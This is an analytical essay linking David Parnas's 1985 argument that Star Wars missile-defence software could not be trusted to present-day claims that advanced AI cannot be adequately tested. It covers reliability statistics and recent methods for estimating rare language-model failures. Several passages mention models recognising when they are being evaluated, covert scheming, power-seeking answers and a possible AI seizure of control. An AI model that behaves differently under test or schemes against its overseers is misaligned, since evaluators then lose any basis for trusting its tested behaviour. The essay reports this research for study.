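# The 1985 critique of "Star Wars" software and the argument that advanced AI cannot be tested

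## The 1985 argument that missile-defence software could not be trusted

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), widely known as "Star Wars", was an American programme to defend the country against nuclear missiles. President Ronald Reagan started it in March 1983, when he asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". In 1985 David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from one of the programme's advisory panels. He argued that nobody could ever trust the software SDI needed, because its programmers could not know the enemy's weapons and tactics, nobody could test it under real conditions, and it would have to work the first time. People now make arguments of the same form about AI, mostly about learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. A spam filter trained on messages that users have marked as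 junk is one example of a learned system.

### What the software had to do

The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the report of the panel that Parnas left, describes the physical problem. A missile burns its engines for several minutes, during which it is hot, fragile and easy to see. It then releases a small carrier vehicle, which sends about ten warheads on separate paths and in future would probably release decoys too. The warheads and decoys coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Once they re-enter the atmosphere, the defence may have as little as 40 seconds left. The panel assumed at least one layer of sensors and weapons for each of these phases, some in orbit and some on the ground.

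Battle-management software was to coordinate the defence by tracking the missiles, telling warheads from decoys, assigning weapons to targets and checking whether each shot had worked. In *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a 1990 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Adams wrote that the software would have to handle thousands of launches, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys. Estimates of the software's length began at 10 million lines of code and later passed 40 million.

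Parnas had spent more than eight years working on programs for military aircraft, and he did not object to weapons work in general. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985), in the New York Times, reported that he was still a consultant to the Navy. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight short essays he submitted with his letter of resignation on 28 June. One deals with artificial intelligence and another with mathematical proofs of programs, but his main argument is in the second essay, on why the SDI software would be untrustworthy, where he lists six characteristics of the battle-management system.

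### Six characteristics

Parnas began with the software's need to find, track and shoot at targets whose flight characteristics nobody could know for certain before the battle, and to distinguish them from equally unfamiliar decoys. That uncertainty is a problem for the specification, the exact statement of what a system must do, which engineers use to build the system, test it or prove it correct. A lift's specification might require the doors to stay shut while the car is moving, and an inspector can check that. Programmers of fire-control software need similarly exact information about enemy weapons, because they use the weapons' expected behaviour to decide how the program recognises a target, how often it samples its sensors and how it filters out noise. Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors" if the enemy could change that behaviour on the day of battle.

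The computers would also be under attack. They would form a network with the sensors and weapons, and nobody could predict which parts would survive or how well the links would work. Engineers knew how to write "fail-soft" software, which keeps going in a reduced way when components break. But Parnas had seen it succeed only where past experience showed which failures to expect, component failures were rare and statistically independent (one did not make another more likely), the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold in a nuclear war.

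Third, the SDI software could not be tested under realistic conditions, because those conditions were a full nuclear attack. Parnas pointed out that no one had ever installed a large software system without extensive realistic testing. Even a minor change to a military aircraft's software required ground tests and then flight tests that came close to battle conditions, and bugs still turned up in combat.

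Programmers would also have no time to repair SDI's software in use, because the war SDI was meant to fight would last 30 to 90 minutes. Military programs usually became reliable through such repairs. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam, trucks that carried computers had debugging notes on their walls.

The fifth characteristic was the deadlines, since an interception computed too late is useless. Programmers of such systems commonly work out the heaviest possible load in advance and build a schedule that can handle it. Here even the worst case was unknown, because the load would depend on what the enemy launched, and the available computing power would depend on what the enemy had destroyed. The last characteristic was size. The battle-management program would be larger than any before it. It would have to connect many sensors and weapons, most of them with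 large programs of their own, which separate teams would keep changing for years after deployment.

Most of these difficulties are common on their own. *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), a computer scientist's guide to teaching the dispute, lists six complicating properties, such as an intelligent adversary and a need for real-time response. It compares SDI with chess programs, telephone switching, the space shuttle, nuclear power plants and fighter jets, and finds that only SDI has all six in full.

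### The argument in steps

Parnas wrote for general readers and did not set his case out as a proof. Its steps are not hard to recover, though one of them has to be supplied:

1. SDI could replace deterrence, the threat of retaliation that keeps each side from attacking, only if the United States had good grounds before any war for high confidence that the software would work.
2. Good grounds for confidence in a large program come from checking it against a specification, from testing it under realistic conditions, or from using it and repairing the errors that appear.
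3. Nobody can write an adequate specification in advance, because it depends on what the enemy builds and does and on which parts of the network survive.
4. Nobody can test the software under realistic conditions before the war.
5. The first real use would be the war itself, which would be over before anyone could repair anything.
6. Therefore the United States would not have good grounds for high confidence that the software would work.
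7. Therefore SDI could not replace deterrence.

Size is not one of the premises. It makes errors more likely, but Parnas held that the other characteristics were enough without it, and Bowyer leaves it out of his reconstruction for the same reason. Bowyer also suggests that the missing specification might be enough on its own, since nobody can know whether they have written the right program if they do not know what the right program is. That seems too quick, because fighter-jet software also faces a clever enemy, yet pilots come to trust it because it flies many times and engineers fix what goes wrong. SDI is unique because it lacks all three sources of confidence at once.

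The second premise, that confidence can come only from those three sources, is unstated, and most of the later disagreement is about it. Parnas's first essay gives the reasoning behind it. A bridge behaves continuously. A slightly heavier lorry bends it slightly more, so an engineer who has tested a few loads can work out the rest. A program has an enormous number of separate states, and a tiny change in the input can send it down a completely different path, so a correct result in one case guarantees little about the next. Testing every case would take far too long. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study for Congress, cites a calculation by the computer scientist John Shore that an exhaustive test of how a pocket calculator adds two eight-digit numbers, at one trial a second, would take about 1.3 billion years.

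The Office of Technology Assessment also quotes a letter to Congress in which engineers at AT&T Bell Laboratories reported that telephone-switching software had about one error in every thousand lines when it first entered the network, despite rigorous tests. Large systems of this kind had become highly dependable only after long use and much modification. This experience is good evidence that tests leave errors behind, but it does not prove that there could be no other way to gain confidence in such software. Parnas was generalising from his extensive knowledge of engineering practice.

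### "Will fail" and "cannot be trusted"

Parnas's argument was about whether anyone could trust the software, although some of his language can be read as a prediction that it would fail. He wrote that many computer scientists believed such systems could not be built, and he told the SDI office that most of the money would be wasted. But he concluded in the second essay that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". He told Mohr in a telephone interview that the worst thing was that "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it". In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, Parnas (1986) argued that nobody would trust the software because nobody could verify its correctness by actual use, and that an untrusted defence would not allow the country to give up deterrence.

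Parnas's six characteristics undermine the case for relying on the SDI software, but they do not rule out that it might have worked when needed. Adams also noticed this, writing that Parnas's views did not show that the software could not function effectively. According to Bowyer, Parnas's standard was the confidence a driver has that the car will start when the key turns, a confidence that rests on the many times it has started before.

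He was not asking for perfection either. The Office of Technology Assessment took a definition of trustworthiness from one of his lectures: confidence that the probability of a catastrophic flaw is acceptably low, with less than 1 in 1,000 as an illustration. When a critic asked how good would be good enough, he replied that "we have to know, with high confidence, how good it is". He also gave the analysts an unusual definition of catastrophic failure, in which the United States bases its defence on the assumption that the system works and then somebody discovers a major flaw. By this definition, the damage comes from misplaced reliance and can happen before anyone fires a missile.

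The Office of Technology Assessment went further and made a "will fail" claim. It judged that there was a significant probability, "large enough to take seriously", of catastrophic failure in the system's first and presumably only war. It counted a failure as catastrophic if the system lost at least 90 per cent of its expected performance, for example by stopping only 1,000 warheads when it was built to destroy 10,000. The analysts gave no figure for the probability, and it is unclear how they could have calculated one.

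A system that worked in battle would refute the prediction that the software would fail. It would not refute Parnas's claim that the software could not be trusted, because the country would have to decide whether to rely on the system before that battle. To answer him, a defender had to show how anyone could have good grounds for confidence beforehand. Several defenders argued instead that the software could be built. Frederick Brooks, a leading software engineer, told a Senate subcommittee that he saw no reason why existing technology could not build it. Charles Seitz, a member of the panel who had stayed on, argued in a public debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1985 that a hierarchical, modular design made it feasible. Bowyer summarises that debate as one man saying "We can't test it" and the other replying "We can build it".

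In its written report, the Eastport Study Group addressed the argument more directly. It accepted that the software would contain errors and could not be tested at full scale short of war, but held that a good design could tolerate the errors, and that simulation and tests of small parts could show how the whole system would perform. It argued that a decentralised system would be easier to write and to test this way because its parts would depend less on tight coordination. Commander James Offutt, the SDI official who received Parnas's letter, also told Mohr he was convinced that simulation would make realistic testing possible.

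Both sides accepted that nobody could rehearse the war, but they disagreed about whether anything else could substitute for a rehearsal. They also assumed different goals. Parnas judged the system against Reagan's stated goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete, which would require the country to have extremely high confidence in its shield. The Eastport panel did not expect early deployments to be "near-perfect" and thought they would be useful if they made Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. A defence with that purpose can leave deterrence in place, so the first premise no longer applies. Parnas's conclusion about the software would still hold, but much less would depend on it.

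The United States never built the system that Reagan described, so neither Parnas's argument nor the panel's answer was ever tested against it. The Pentagon was still working on missile defence more than twenty years later, according to the website Wordyard (2007). An assessment that Bowyer quoted in 2002 said that no American interception test had yet used a real battle-management system to combine data from different sensors and direct an interceptor.

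## How the argument passed into debates about AI

Artificial intelligence was part of the SDI dispute from the start. In 1984 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range military research, began the Strategic Computing Program, a five-year, $600 million attempt to build intelligent weapons. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, traces the program to early-1980s optimism about what computers could do for the military. SDI was separate, but according to the 1985 Peace Magazine article *Star Wars*, its computers would probably use AI as well.

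### Two meanings of AI

One of Parnas's eight essays addressed the hope that AI would solve the problems with the SDI software. He thought people used the term "AI" in two senses. One was a set of problems that only human intelligence had previously been able to solve. The other was a set of techniques, called heuristic or rule-based programming, in which programmers ask experts how they solve a problem and turn the experts' rules of thumb into a program. A medical program of this kind might contain hundreds of rules such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis".

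Parnas had seen good work on AI problems, but each solution relied on methods specific to its problem. Success at recognising speech was therefore no reason to expect a program that could recognise warheads.

Parnas distrusted rule-based AI because the rules that experts give are often incomplete, inaccurate or inconsistent. Programmers then improve the program by trial and error, adding a rule whenever they find a case that the old rules get wrong, until nobody understands the program well or can predict its behaviour. An ordinary program can at least start from an analysis of the problem that other people can check. Trial and error also depends on repeated testing, and SDI would have had no tests under real conditions.

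### Other critics in the 1980s

Paul Edwards connected the two subjects before Parnas did. In February 1985, as a graduate student, he wrote in The Nation about DARPA's plans to give computers a part in nuclear decisions. He argued that because humans program computers and can never foresee every situation, computers "will always be untrustworthy nuclear guardians". Kreitner (2025) reintroduced the passage to the magazine's readers in *A Warning From the Past About the Dangers of AI*.

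Jon Jacky, a software specialist, is the clearest example from the 1980s of one critic who criticised both SDI and AI weapons. His article "The 'Star Wars' Defense Won't Compute" appeared in The Atlantic in June 1985, the month Parnas resigned. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a web page that collects these writings, he says he believes it was the first article in a popular publication to explain that software would be a serious problem for SDI. The article also introduced general readers to AI. That autumn he reported on the debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the newsletter of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaigning group. Bowyer's *Video Review* records that Parnas shared the platform there with Joseph Weizenbaum, whose program Eliza had imitated a psychotherapist in the 1960s. In 1987 Jacky published a long book chapter on the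 Strategic Computing Program, covering DARPA's part in launching American computer science, criticism of the programme and its defenders' replies.

These critics' objections to SDI and to military AI differed. Augarten's 1986 PC Magazine column, *Can Computers Be Fail-Safe?*, attacked SDI together with the Army's plan for an unmanned tank, the Air Force's computerised copilot and the Navy's AI systems for warships. He wrote that nothing could replace repeated testing under real conditions. Such testing might be possible for the tank, he added, but only actual combat could test SDI. The tank was the easier of the two to test, although it would have used far more AI than a conventional missile defence.

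The 1985 critique contained two arguments. The first was that nobody could rehearse a nuclear war, a problem for SDI however programmers wrote its software. The second applied to any use of AI: heuristic methods produce programs that nobody understands. Both arguments later entered the debate about AI by different routes, but only the second one's route is clearly documented.

### McCarthy's reply

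John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", took the other side. He had also originated some of the main methods for proving that programs meet their specifications, so he had a professional interest in what they could do. His views survive in computer files from the summer of 1985.

McCarthy's *Statement on SDI* (1985), dated 7 August, responded to a news report in the journal Science. According to the report, Parnas charged that SDI's goal was unattainable because of "inherent limitations in software reliability". The report also quoted another computer scientist, Anthony Ralston, who saw no prospect of anyone writing 10 million or 100 million correct lines of code. McCarthy answered that no principle of computer science rules out writing any particular number of correct lines. There might be a controversy among computer scientists, he wrote, but "it's not about computer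 science". He feared that his colleagues were exaggerating the relevance of their expertise to oppose SDI.

This answers Ralston well. It is weaker against Parnas, whose argument requires neither perfect code nor a premise about size. But McCarthy was right that no theorem supported the claim, and a defender could reasonably ask whether new methods might make the experience Parnas relied on outdated.

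In a letter dated 31 July, McCarthy (1985) proposed that mathematicians could prove parts of the SDI software correct, with computers checking the proofs, and that engineers could simulate battles "more stressing than a real attack". As an example of success, he cited the software AT&T had used to move the telephone network to electronic switching. He wrote that it had 50 million lines and 14,000 interconnections, compared with an estimated 4,500 interconnections for SDI, and that it had worked well from the moment it went into operation.

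The example is weaker than it looks. The letter from Bell Laboratories' engineers to Congress contradicts it, since they had found that such software became dependable only through long use. Telephone engineers can also roughly predict a day's calls and bring a new system into service one exchange at a time. McCarthy also seems to have been unsure of the figures, since in an earlier draft he put the AT&T program at about 10 million instructions, the length then expected for SDI.

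The missing specification is also a problem for his two methods. A simulated attack can contain twice as many warheads as the real one and still leave out the decoy that the enemy actually builds. A proof shows that a program behaves correctly if the assumptions about the enemy are correct. In his working notes, *Computing for SDI*, McCarthy (1985) recognised that the programs would have to adapt to uncertainty about enemy weapons, and thought this made proofs especially important, but he did not explain where their assumptions would come from. He also noted, fairly, that a defence need not be perfect to deter an attack, but that is the Eastport panel's goal, which is more modest than President Reagan's.

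One of the founders of AI proposed no AI techniques for making the software reliable. He and Parnas both looked to mathematics and disciplined testing, but disagreed about how much these methods could achieve.

Defenders of SDI repeatedly appealed to simulation. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) argues that a computer "will not know whether a simulation is real or not" and must therefore treat every simulated attack as a real one. This was true of SDI's computers but did not answer the critics, who doubted that the simulated attack would resemble the Soviet one. The assumption is unsafe for today's AI models, because some can recognise that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

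### What Parnas said about AI later

Parnas returned to AI in October 2017 with *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a column in Communications of the ACM. By then, researchers mostly trained systems on data instead of writing down experts' rules. Parnas thought his objection still applied, because a learning algorithm is also a heuristic: it may fail in unusual situations, and incomplete or biased data can mislead it. He was dismissive of neural networks, a judgement that now looks wrong, but the question of whether to trust them does not depend on how capable they are.

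The column does not mention SDI, but several of its examples, which Parnas drew from the early years of AI, resemble the SDI problem on a small scale. Around 1964 a fellow student, Robert Dupchak, built a box that played a coin-matching game and consistently beat everyone. It remembered its opponent's past moves and assumed that the patterns would repeat, so anyone who knew how it worked could defeat it. In 1967 Parnas examined a thesis about a program that answered typed questions about drawings, such as whether there was a triangle inside a rectangle. The program did well in the student's demonstration, but when Parnas tried it himself, he repeatedly found inputs that made it fail. The student's supervisor, Herbert Simon, replied that it "was not designed for antagonistic users".

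In a third case, an AI program of the time lacked a specification. It could generate parsers, the parts of a compiler that break a program into its components. Robert Floyd, a pioneer of parsing, objected that nobody could tell him which kinds of programming language it could handle. Users could see that it often worked, but could not know when it would fail.

Parnas worried most about programs that "almost always work", because people learn to depend on them. He had worried about the same misplaced reliance on SDI. He was relaxed about programs whose errors do not matter, such as a phone assistant that sometimes gives an irrelevant answer. He also accepted heuristics that cannot make the final result wrong. For example, a route planner may use a rule of thumb to decide which roads to examine first if it then checks that no other route is shorter.

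But Parnas now had a stricter standard than in 1985. "We cannot trust a device unless we know how it works", he wrote. In the SDI argument, a program could also earn trust through long use and repair. Many AI products have large numbers of users and are frequently corrected, so the SDI argument does not show that they are untrustworthy. It is also not obvious that trust always requires knowing how something works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. Parnas could reply with his earlier point that programs do not behave continuously, so a long run of successes is weaker evidence about the next case than it is in medicine. That reply seems serious for systems whose rare failures would be disastrous, but much less so for a spam filter.

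Parnas (2018) presented his demands of engineers as commandments in a Montreal talk, *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers must know when their product is trustworthy and tell users when it is not. They should use physics and mathematics to guarantee correct results, and use collected data only to improve performance. His closing advice was "Fear sloppiness, not power", which sets him apart from people who worry that AI will become too capable to control. In a 2019 letter to *Communications of the ACM*, he extended the complaint beyond AI, writing that the danger exists "whenever a program's precise behavior is not known to its developers".

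Parnas (2025) gave a keynote at the International Conference on Software Engineering in Ottawa on 30 April. According to its abstract, he would explain why AI software "has always been, and always will be, untrustworthy". He also argued that regulating AI software specifically would be very difficult. He instead proposed a set of properties that regulators should require of all critical computer systems, which would also protect people from dangerous AI. This approach has the advantage of not requiring a definition of AI, a term that Parnas has long complained has no accepted definition.

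Parnas's "always will be" goes further than anything in his case against SDI, which concerned one system and one kind of war. Whether the claim holds depends partly on how "AI" is defined. Parnas conceded in 2017 that there might be a sound mechanism behind the label, and a program that somebody had shown to work correctly would meet his standard whatever its makers called it. The claim is convincing if "AI" means methods whose results nobody can show to be correct, but it does not establish that learned systems must always be among them.

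### Influence or parallel

The influence of Parnas's objection on current AI work is easiest to trace in requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system should do. Daniel Berry, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who works on requirements for AI systems, quotes the 2019 letter at length in *Origins of RE for AI* (Berry, 2023), including the remark that a good engineer whose device surprised him "would feel shame not pride". Berry again began with Parnas in a January 2026 seminar, *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* (Berry, 2026), then asked what kind of specification would allow anyone to determine whether an AI is correct.

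The two debates also share some people and venues. Peter Neumann moderated the RISKS Digest (1985), an online forum about the dangers of computers. In August 1985, when the forum was new, a reader complained that another mailing list was already discussing "Star Wars" and Parnas's resignation. Parnas's 2017 column appeared in "Inside Risks", a series associated with Neumann, and Parnas thanked him for comments on a draft.

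Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI systems to do what people intend, often argue that the first use that really matters may be one from which nobody can recover. This resembles the argument about rehearsing a nuclear war. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) makes the case without relying on SDI. Its main examples are two Mars missions and the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. The Maginot Line is close to Parnas's first characteristic, since its builders also prepared for an attack whose form the enemy would choose.

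*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) provides a more direct link. It collects reasons from many fields for thinking that people cannot control advanced AI, and quotes a writer named Smith on the "inherent limitations to what can be proven about computers and computer programs". This is almost certainly Brian Cantwell Smith, who wrote about computers and nuclear war in 1985. If so, part of that year's debate reached the AI safety literature directly. However, it is one quotation in a long collection, and it concerns mathematical proof rather than the lack of a realistic test.

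Even people who know missile defence well do not always use SDI as their example when writing about AI. The historian Rebecca Slayton has written a book on computing and missile defence, but when she looked for lessons about military AI in *The Promise and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), she chose the Patriot, an anti-aircraft system that the Army adapted to stop missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. As an air defence it had run for a few hours at a time. Against missiles it ran for days without a restart, which exposed a timing error, and it failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) also starts from something other than SDI, in this case military field testing, which ends with exercises by live forces.

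This evidence suggests that the alignment argument developed independently of the SDI argument. The evidence is incomplete, because the literature is so large that a citation could easily have been missed, and people can absorb an argument without citing it. Bowyer designed his teaching material on the SDI debate for undergraduate courses in ethics and software engineering, so some AI researchers may have encountered it as students. But independent discovery is quite plausible, because anyone who thinks about a system that must work in a situation they cannot rehearse is likely to arrive at a similar argument. The fact that two groups did so suggests that the form of the argument is a natural one, but it is not evidence that the premises are true of AI, and each premise has to be checked separately.

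| Premise about SDI | Counterpart about AI |
|---|---|
| The country needs good grounds for confidence before the war, because it must decide beforehand whether to rely on the system. | People need good grounds for confidence before they give an AI system power that they could not take back. |
| Confidence comes from a specification, from realistic tests, or from use and repair. | The same three sources apply. Parnas now also requires an understanding of how the system works. |
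| Nobody can write an adequate specification, because the enemy chooses the weapons and tactics. | Nobody can state exactly what a general-purpose system should do in every situation, and hostile users look for inputs that make it fail. |
| Nobody can stage a full nuclear attack as a test. | Nobody can safely stage a situation in which an AI system could really seize control, and a model may recognise a staged one. |
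| The first real use is the war, which ends before anyone can repair the software. | The first critical try is a use in which a failure could not be undone. Most present AI products are not in this position, since developers can correct them in use. |

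## How much confidence successful tests can give

Parnas and his opponents disagreed about whether anything could replace a rehearsal of the war. They said less about how much confidence a successful rehearsal would have given, or how many would have been needed. Both questions have fairly precise statistical answers if the tests match the conditions of use. That assumption often fails in practice, but it makes the arithmetic simple.

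### The bound from clean tests

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing each test, and the tests are independent, so that one result does not affect the next. The probability that it passes one test is 1 − p, and the probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. An unreliable system is unlikely to manage a long run of passes. Statisticians therefore look for the highest failure rate at which such a run would still happen 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

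p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After a large number n of tests without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Tests passed without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95 per cent confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

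The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, fewer than one in twenty such series of tests would finish without a failure. The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the tests alone cannot show this.

A common requirement for critical equipment in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The same reasoning works for hours of operation, so to show that equipment meets this requirement, engineers would need to run it for about 3 billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years, without a failure. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years.

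Suppose a developer tests a chatbot in 10,000 conversations and finds no harmful answers. The upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If the chatbot then holds a billion conversations a day, the test result is consistent with up to 300,000 harmful answers a day.

Developers sometimes publish results from fewer tests than this. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model trained not to covertly pursue its own aims, or "scheme". By the 3/n rule, the model could still misgrade in about 1 in 900 runs.

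### The results of 1993

Two articles published in 1993 applied this kind of reasoning to software that people's lives depend on. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli worked at NASA's Langley Research Center. They calculated that engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. (These figures are longer than the ones above mainly because one in a billion per flight is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour.)

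In practice, programmers fix the errors that tests reveal, so a program improves during testing. Butler and Finelli asked whether engineers could measure that improvement and extrapolate from it. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one of six programs failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would need to remove 23 errors to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take more than 300,000 years.

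Progress slows because the errors that cause the most failures usually appear first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same pattern in test data from a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, testers had run the system for 22 times its estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, they had run it for 70 times the new estimate. They also cited data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

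Littlewood and Strigini's best-known result concerns a program that has never failed. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with some degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. If the observer starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate and then sees the program run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

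When t equals t₀, this is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of running for another thousand without failure, and a 95 per cent chance of running for only about another 53. An even chance of a billion future hours without failure would require a billion failure-free hours first, or about 115,000 years. That is less than the 340,000 years above because an even chance is a weaker assurance than 95 per cent confidence.

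An observer who already has good reasons to trust the program can be more confident, but little of that confidence then comes from the tests. Littlewood and Strigini considered someone who wants a 50% chance that the program will run for a million hours without failing, but is prepared to test it for only a thousand. That person must more or less believe, before testing starts, that the program has that chance.

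The developer's record is one possible reason for such a belief. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous uses, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten uses, that probability is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance of failure. Combining a good record with clean tests helps, but Littlewood and Strigini thought it would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. They concluded that even if engineers did build software this reliable, nobody would know it until the software had been used very extensively.

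These results put numbers on Parnas's view that confidence comes from long use. Littlewood and Strigini cited a 1990 article by Parnas and two colleagues for the standard way to calculate confidence bounds.

None of this sets a fixed limit on what tests can establish. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that readers often thought they had claimed such a limit, typically one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They stood by their main message but noted that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. With such tests, engineers have to worry more about whether the test equipment is sound and whether the program that checks the results can recognise a failure.

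Engineers can also design a system so that its software doesn't need to be so reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection a plant needed had to come from something other than that software.

### No realistic trials, or very many

Butler and Finelli found one exception to their pessimistic conclusion: if a system acts rarely and can be tested quickly, engineers can test many years' worth of use in a short time. If a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the 1.14 million years of testing drop to 16 days.

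A missile shield would be used more rarely than almost any other system. Parnas's lecture gave an illustrative standard of a probability of catastrophic failure below 1 in 1,000. If this means the failure rate per attack, the 3/n rule requires about 3,000 rehearsals without a failure, which is not many by the standards of software testing. But SDI's engineers could not hold even one realistic rehearsal, and with no tests the failure rate could be anything up to 100 per cent. Even ten full-scale rehearsals without a failure would not have ruled out a failure rate of 26 per cent. The obstacle was making the tests realistic, since simulation could easily have supplied 3,000 runs.

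AI developers are in nearly the opposite position. They can run thousands of test conversations cheaply, and a popular product gathers experience faster than any aircraft. A billion conversations without a failure would lower the limit to 3 in a billion. But a person or, more likely, another program has to check all those conversations, and if the checker overlooks a certain kind of harmful answer, it won't count those answers as failures. The results also apply only to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad repair can make a program less reliable by an unknown amount, and retraining a model can presumably do the same.

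Calling AI systems "untestable" is therefore misleading unless one says which failures one means. If a shop can tolerate one wrong answer in a thousand from its customer-service chatbot, a few thousand representative tests are enough. The number of tests required becomes a serious obstacle when a single failure would be a disaster, because the acceptable failure rate may be too low for any practical amount of testing to confirm.

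### Forecasting failures that tests have not shown

The 3/n rule uses only the fact that every test passed. Language models offer more information because they choose their words partly at random, so the same request for instructions to make chlorine gas might produce 999 refusals and one useful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this randomness to predict failures that had not yet appeared. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, an AI company.

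Their method starts with what they call the elicitation probability of a query: the probability that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can estimate this by asking the same question many times, or by reading off the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful text. Even when no test has produced a harmful answer, some queries come closer than others. The forecast then takes three steps:

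1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest-scoring queries and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to rarer queries, for example to the worst one in 100,000.

The expectation of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel distribution, which gives a straight line.

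The researchers tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they falsely reassure developers. In the tests of worst-case queries, the method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. The researchers also had some success in forecasting when a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, although such answers may be a poor guide to how it would act in a realistic setting.

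A forecast that could be wrong by a factor of ten is still useful to a developer who would otherwise know only that 900 tests had gone well. But it assumes that the queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. Because the line is fitted to ten points, the forecast is also sensitive to which queries were in the test. And the researchers checked forecasts for at most a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, while a billion conversations is a million times as many as a thousand tests.

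Jones and colleagues thought the method would extend to larger deployments with only slightly more extrapolation. Butler and Finelli objected to this kind of reasoning because experiments with moderately reliable software can show that a statistical model is wrong, but not that it stays right at failure rates too low to observe. Their objection seems correct, so confidence in such forecasts should fall as they move further beyond the tested range.

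Later researchers have found ways to measure how often a model fails on a given query with much less computation. To show why this matters, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download. When they took only the model's most likely answer, 1.6 per cent of the requests produced something harmful, but 74 per cent did so at least once when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

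To avoid drawing so many samples, they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then corrected for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes to the wording of a request could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one request may not apply to another.

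Reichherzer and colleagues worked with models that had received extra training to make a particular failure rarer. In one example, the model had to write code that compared passwords without leaking information through the time the comparison took. The researchers reversed the effect of the extra training until failures became common, measured the failure rate, and used it to calculate the rate for the model with its extra training intact. With about 1,000 checked answers and a preliminary scan that needed little computation, they could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands of answers. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

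An altered model may fail in different ways from the original. If it rarely produces a kind of failure that matters in the original, the estimate can be badly wrong, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid this by sampling only from the original model and repeatedly shifting their effort towards partial answers that seem to be heading for a failure.

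These methods weaken the claim that researchers can measure a rare failure only by waiting for it. However, one failure in 100,000 is still 10,000 times as frequent as one in a billion. The methods also require researchers to define failure in advance, so they help little with failures nobody has thought of.

### What an assurance case adds
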